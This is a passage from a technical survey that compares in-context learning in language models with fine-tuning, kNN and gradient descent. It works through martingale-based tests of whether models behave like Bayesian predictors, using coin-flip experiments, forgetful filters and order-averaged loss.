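Shen and colleagues consider variants of gradient descent that are sensitive to the order of the examples. They note that the construction of Akyürek and colleagues takes the examples one at a time, and they compare prompting with two order-sensitive training methods, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Prompting was still much more sensitive to order, and they conclude that it is unlikely to be equivalent even to variants of gradient descent. But they applied SGD and Adam to LLaMA-7B's own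 weights, and the effect of order there is weak evidence of its effect on a small model inside the activations. A proper test of an online variant would specify the variant and predict how its answers depend on the order of the examples.

### Comparing the outputs

Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples. They used 1 to 8 examples from four classification datasets and fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, testing four learning rates. In some runs they trained only the value matrix of one middle or deep layer, where earlier work suggested a hidden model might be. They measured accuracy, how many of the ten most probable next tokens the two models shared, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were.

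Prompting and fine-tuning differed clearly on all three measures. Two prompts with the same examples in different orders gave much more similar outputs than a prompt and a fine-tuned model did. Fine-tuning was also much less effective. With 8 examples it reached 42% accuracy on AG News and 49% on the sentiment dataset SST-2, and it needed 512 examples to reach 69% and 75%.

These results are good evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B doesn't have the same effect as fine-tuning it. This fits Deutch and colleagues' doubts about the similar claim by Dai and colleagues. The results are weaker evidence against gradient descent in general. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with each other, most pairs with different learning rates or training times also had little overlap, so low overlap doesn't show that two models learned by different algorithms. The fine-tuning also differed from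 the constructions, which take a few steps on a simple model. It made 200 passes over 8 examples, which will usually overfit a model with 7 billion parameters.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search all possible hidden models and that their strong hypothesis may be too strong. They describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

### Resembling two classifiers at once

Another approach is to compare a prompted model with simpler learning methods. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat with logistic regression and k-nearest neighbours (kNN) on six datasets. Logistic regression fits a linear classifier, usually by a gradient-based method, while kNN takes a vote among the most similar examples. For each test item, they selected the most similar training examples and gave them to the language model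 and both classifiers.

They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two classifiers always give the same label and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with ten examples:

| Dataset | kNN accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy | GPT-4o-mini accuracy | Kappa, GPT-4o-mini and kNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88% | 88% | 89% | 0.87 |
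| News Category | 82% | 83% | 87% | 0.67 |
| AuTexTification | 59% | 58% | 58% | 0.09 |
| Implicit Prompts | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0.33 |
| SST-2 | 72% | 73% | 92% | 0.44 |
| SemEval-2019 | 46% | 56% | 70% | 0.30 |

On AuTexTification, a dataset of human-written and machine-generated text, all three have nearly the same accuracy. But the language model and kNN hardly agree on individual texts, so their similar accuracy doesn't mean they compute the same function.

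Narnoli and Surdeanu found that the language models behaved like both classifiers on some datasets and were slightly closer to kNN on average. They take this as evidence that attention works more like kNN than like gradient descent. But high agreement is expected on an easy dataset. On AG News, which has four topics, two classifiers with about 88% accuracy and unrelated errors would have a kappa of about 0.7. The actual kappa was 0.87, so they share some errors, perhaps because some stories are ambiguous or some examples are misleading.

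A model's resemblance to both gradient descent and kNN also can't show which one it uses, because the two methods resemble each other. The first gradient step from zero is a similarity-weighted vote among the examples, which is close to what kNN computes. The methods become even more alike when the prompt includes only examples similar to the test item, since most of those examples often have the same label. Distinguishing them would require prompts on which they give different answers.

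The cases where the language model did much better are more informative. On SST-2, GPT-4o-mini was about 20 points more accurate than either classifier, so it must have used something besides the labels of ten similar reviews. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that models rely on knowledge from pretraining when the examples are less relevant. Across the six datasets, the model agreed with kNN more when a human annotator judged the examples more relevant (a correlation of 0.80 with 20 examples). Six datasets are few for a correlation, but their explanation fits the evidence for task recognition, including Yin and Steinhardt's finding that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in such tasks.

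### Learning from surprise

Some evidence from language models does appear to favour gradient descent. Narnoli and Surdeanu describe a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues (not the survey's authors) in which rare examples in a prompt influenced a language model more than likely ones did. Psycholinguists call this the inverse frequency effect and know it from structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just read or heard. As *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) explains, the effect follows if people learn from their prediction errors, because an unexpected structure produces a larger error and so a larger update. Gradient descent also makes larger updates when errors are larger.

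Bayesian inference also produces the inverse frequency effect, in which more surprising examples change predictions more. With a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the predicted probability of heads after 8 heads in a row is 9/10. Another head raises it to 10/11, a change of 0.009. A tail lowers it to 9/11, a change of 0.082, which is nine times as large. The effect is therefore evidence against mechanisms whose updates don't depend on surprise, but it doesn't distinguish gradient descent from Bayesian inference.

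Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that contain a model's earlier answers and their scores. They prove that attention can weight the answers by score as REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm for reinforcement learning, does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions. The proof is by construction, so it shows that attention could compute this weighting, not that trained models do.

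### The martingale property

Researchers can test the Bayesian account without knowing a language model's prior by checking whether its predictions have the martingale property. This property requires the model's current prediction to equal the average of its possible next predictions, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each outcome.

Take a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, and suppose it has landed heads 3 times in 4 flips. The prediction for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. If the next flip is heads, the prediction will rise to 5/7. If it is tails, the prediction will fall to 4/7. The average is

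(2/3 × 5/7) + (1/3 × 4/7) = 10/21 + 4/21 = 2/3

The next flip will change a Bayesian predictor's prediction, but the expected change is zero. If it weren't, the prediction should already have been different.

The property is necessary for Bayesian inference about such a coin, but not sufficient. Predicting the observed frequency of heads, 3/4 here, also passes the test, because (3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4.

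Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned the property into tests for language models. They gave a model some data, let it generate a continuation, and repeated this many times. If the model has the martingale property, its continuations must pass two checks:

- The average value must be the same at every position in the continuation.
- A generated value must not help to predict whether later values will be higher or lower than the one right after it.

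A third test measures the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias by estimating the bias from each continuation and taking the spread of the estimates. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed flips, so four times as many flips should roughly halve it.

A finite sample never satisfies such equalities exactly, so Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian predictor and checked whether the language models stayed within its range of variation. They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

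In the coin experiments, the models were given 50 flips. Most models passed both checks on continuations of 25 flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common on continuations of 100 flips. Given 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean −1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other settings. The third experiment used sentences about whether each of 80 patients had a certain symptom and a certain disease. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models in the main comparison, both failed.

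In the uncertainty test, the spread shrank at less than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had little data. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral 7B came closer to that rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

### What a violation refutes

The failures on long continuations are the least surprising because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors accumulate when a model reads its own output. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it will do so in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and 63% of continuations of 100. Falck and colleagues therefore rely mostly on short continuations. The failures on bell-curve and patient data are better evidence.

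A Bayesian predictor can fail these tests if it isn't sure that the order of the data carries no information. That assumption, called exchangeability, implies this form of the martingale property. Suppose a predictor considers it equally likely that a series of flips comes from a fair coin and that the flips strictly alternate. After one head, it gives heads a probability of 0.25 on the next flip and 0.75 on the one after that. The martingale property requires these two predictions to be equal, so the predictor fails the test even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly.

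Order matters in almost all text, so exchangeability is a poor assumption for a language model trained on general text. By the log-loss argument, an ideal model would be Bayesian about the sources of its training text, and such a model could well be sensitive to the order of the examples in a prompt. The results of Falck and colleagues refute the claim that these models treat the data as draws from one fixed source and update exactly. This is important because many Bayesian explanations of in-context learning assume that they do. The results don't refute the claim that the models approximate Bayesian inference with some broader prior, but nobody has specified that prior, and the claim makes few predictions without it.

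### Coin flips and forgetting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) are more favourable to the Bayesian account in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They tested open models with up to 12 billion parameters by reading the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Base models (those without instruction tuning) usually gave heads a probability of around 60–80%, whatever bias the prompt described. Adding three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 didn't bring them fully into line with the coin's bias.

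Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin halfway through. The first 50 flips came from a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads, the next 50 from one with a 0.25 chance. Exact Bayesian inference about a fixed coin did not fit the models' predictions well. A version that gradually forgets did much better. It keeps a count α for heads and β for tails, and multiplies both by a number γ before adding each new flip:

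α ← γα + 1 if heads, β ← γβ + 1 if tails, prediction = α / (α + β)

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian inference. With a smaller γ, the filter effectively remembers only about 1/(1 − γ) flips. The best-fitting values ranged from 0.31 to 0.91, so even the longest memory was only about 11 flips. Here is what the filter predicts after 3 heads and 1 tail, starting from a uniform prior:

| Filter | γ | Memory in flips | Prediction if the tail comes last | Prediction if the tail comes first |
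|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference | 1 | all | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Fitted to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | about 8 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Fitted to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | about 2 | 0.44 | 0.92 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the deviations from Bayesian inference to bad priors rather than faulty updates, and describe the discounting of older flips as slight. That description is reasonable for Llama 3.1 8B but not for its instruction-tuned version, whose predictions depend mostly on the last two flips. Forgetting can still be rational if the coin might change, as it did in this experiment, but then the model's prior is about changing coins, and the claim is again different from the original one. Gupta and colleagues explicitly don't claim that language models are themselves Bayesian, only that the models' predictions behave that way.

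The forgetful filter also has the martingale property. If its current prediction is m and its counts add up to N, its next prediction averages (γmN + m)/(γN + 1) = m for any γ. A model could therefore pass both martingale checks of Falck and colleagues and still have a memory of only two flips. Shuffling the flips would reveal this short memory, and so would the uncertainty test, because a fixed memory keeps the spread from shrinking as the data grow.

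In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 coin flips one at a time in a conversation. The models' predictions moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished better between coins. But smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Forgetting alone wouldn't cause this, since it makes predictions more variable without shifting their average. In a second task, the models had to work out which of four types a film viewer belonged to and then predict the viewer's next rating. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably improve their rating predictions. It would improve a Bayesian predictor's, because each prediction is an average over the types, weighted by their probabilities.

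None of these studies covers the strongest models of 2026, partly because such tests work best with exact token probabilities. Gupta and colleagues note that these probabilities are unavailable for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude.

### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail the exact tests. They propose asking how much the failures cost, measured in log loss. Let b be the exact Bayesian prediction, q_g the model's prediction when the examples are in order g, and q̄ the average of these predictions over orders. Then

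average of KL(b‖q_g) = KL(b‖q̄) + J, with J ≥ 0

The left side is the expected extra loss from using one arbitrary order. The first term on the right is the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions over orders, and J is the extra loss that averaging removes. Suppose the Bayesian prediction for heads is 0.67, and the model gives 0.57 for one order and 0.77 for another. Those predictions have extra losses of about 0.03 and 0.04 bits. Their average is 0.67, which has no extra loss, so the model matches the Bayesian prediction on average but not for either order.

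However, averaging over the order of the flips makes for a weak test. For example, a predictor might always expect the last flip to repeat. After 3 heads and 1 tail, it is certain of heads in three quarters of the possible orders and certain of tails in the rest. Its average predicted probability of heads is 0.75, not far from the Bayesian 0.67, even though it uses only the last flip. Any predictor that gives less weight to earlier flips will look more Bayesian after averaging, because averaging gives every flip the same weight.

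The loss for a single order of coin flips is a better measure. After 256 flips, it was 0.020 bits per prediction for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B, once Chlon and colleagues had mixed 1% random guessing into the predictions. Losses this small don't require a long memory. On a roughly fair coin, a forgetful filter with γ = 0.94, which has a memory of about 17 flips, would also lose about 0.02 bits. Averaging over orders reduced the smaller model's loss to about 0.002 bits, so most of its loss came from the order of the flips, as it would with a forgetful filter.

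Results with fewer examples are more informative, because Bayesian inference and simpler methods differ most there. Chlon and colleagues gave the models pairs of numbers from a noisy linear relationship and compared their predictions with those of full Bayesian inference and of ordinary least squares with a fixed amount of noise. The Bayesian prediction is more spread out when there are few examples or the query is unusual. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the Bayesian prediction in 95% of cases. A general tendency to make spread-out predictions could explain that, but the spread of the model's predictions also correlated with the Bayesian spread across queries, at 0.57 with four examples and 0.74 with 16.

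They also found that a probe could read the number of heads and the number of flips almost perfectly from Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Copying the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another restored 85–88% of the difference between the two prompts' predictions, while copying random parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses something closely related to the counts. Like the two-coin counter, it may use them without reweighting any hypotheses, since a method based on simple frequencies would need the same counts.

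This approach changes the claim more than it defends it. The new claim, that the model loses little compared with a Bayesian predictor, is useful, measurable and well supported for these simple tasks. But it is a claim of approximate functional equivalence, which different procedures can satisfy equally well. Chlon and colleagues say that their results do not show that transformers instantiate literal posterior distributions.

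### Do beliefs settle down?

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies the martingale idea to ordinary questions. The study tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 4, DeepSeek and Gemini as they reasoned about forecasts, controversial opinions and reviews of research papers. A separate model rated how strongly the tested model believed a statement before and after reasoning. For a Bayesian reasoner, the first rating should not predict the change between the two. He and colleagues found that it usually did, because the models tended to become more convinced of whatever they already leaned towards.

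This is evidence against ideal Bayesian reasoning, but the martingale property holds on average only according to the reasoner's own beliefs, which may be miscalibrated. If a forecaster gives 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, evidence will tend to push those forecasts up. The study also tests reasoning about a question rather than learning a task from examples.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reply to Falck and colleagues in *From Drift to Coherence*. Kim's team asked Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with all the earlier answers in the prompt. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers, which violates the martingale property, and then stabilised. They reduced the drift by starting the list with a few answers that the model had given separately, and also by fine-tuning the model to make its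 early predictions match its later ones. They conclude that the violation is largely temporary in this setting.

Stable beliefs could still be inaccurate. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from the long list. Starting the list with five separate answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and that the property is not sufficient to show Bayesian inference. For example, a model that picked its first answer at random and repeated it forever would have the martingale property exactly, without having learned anything.
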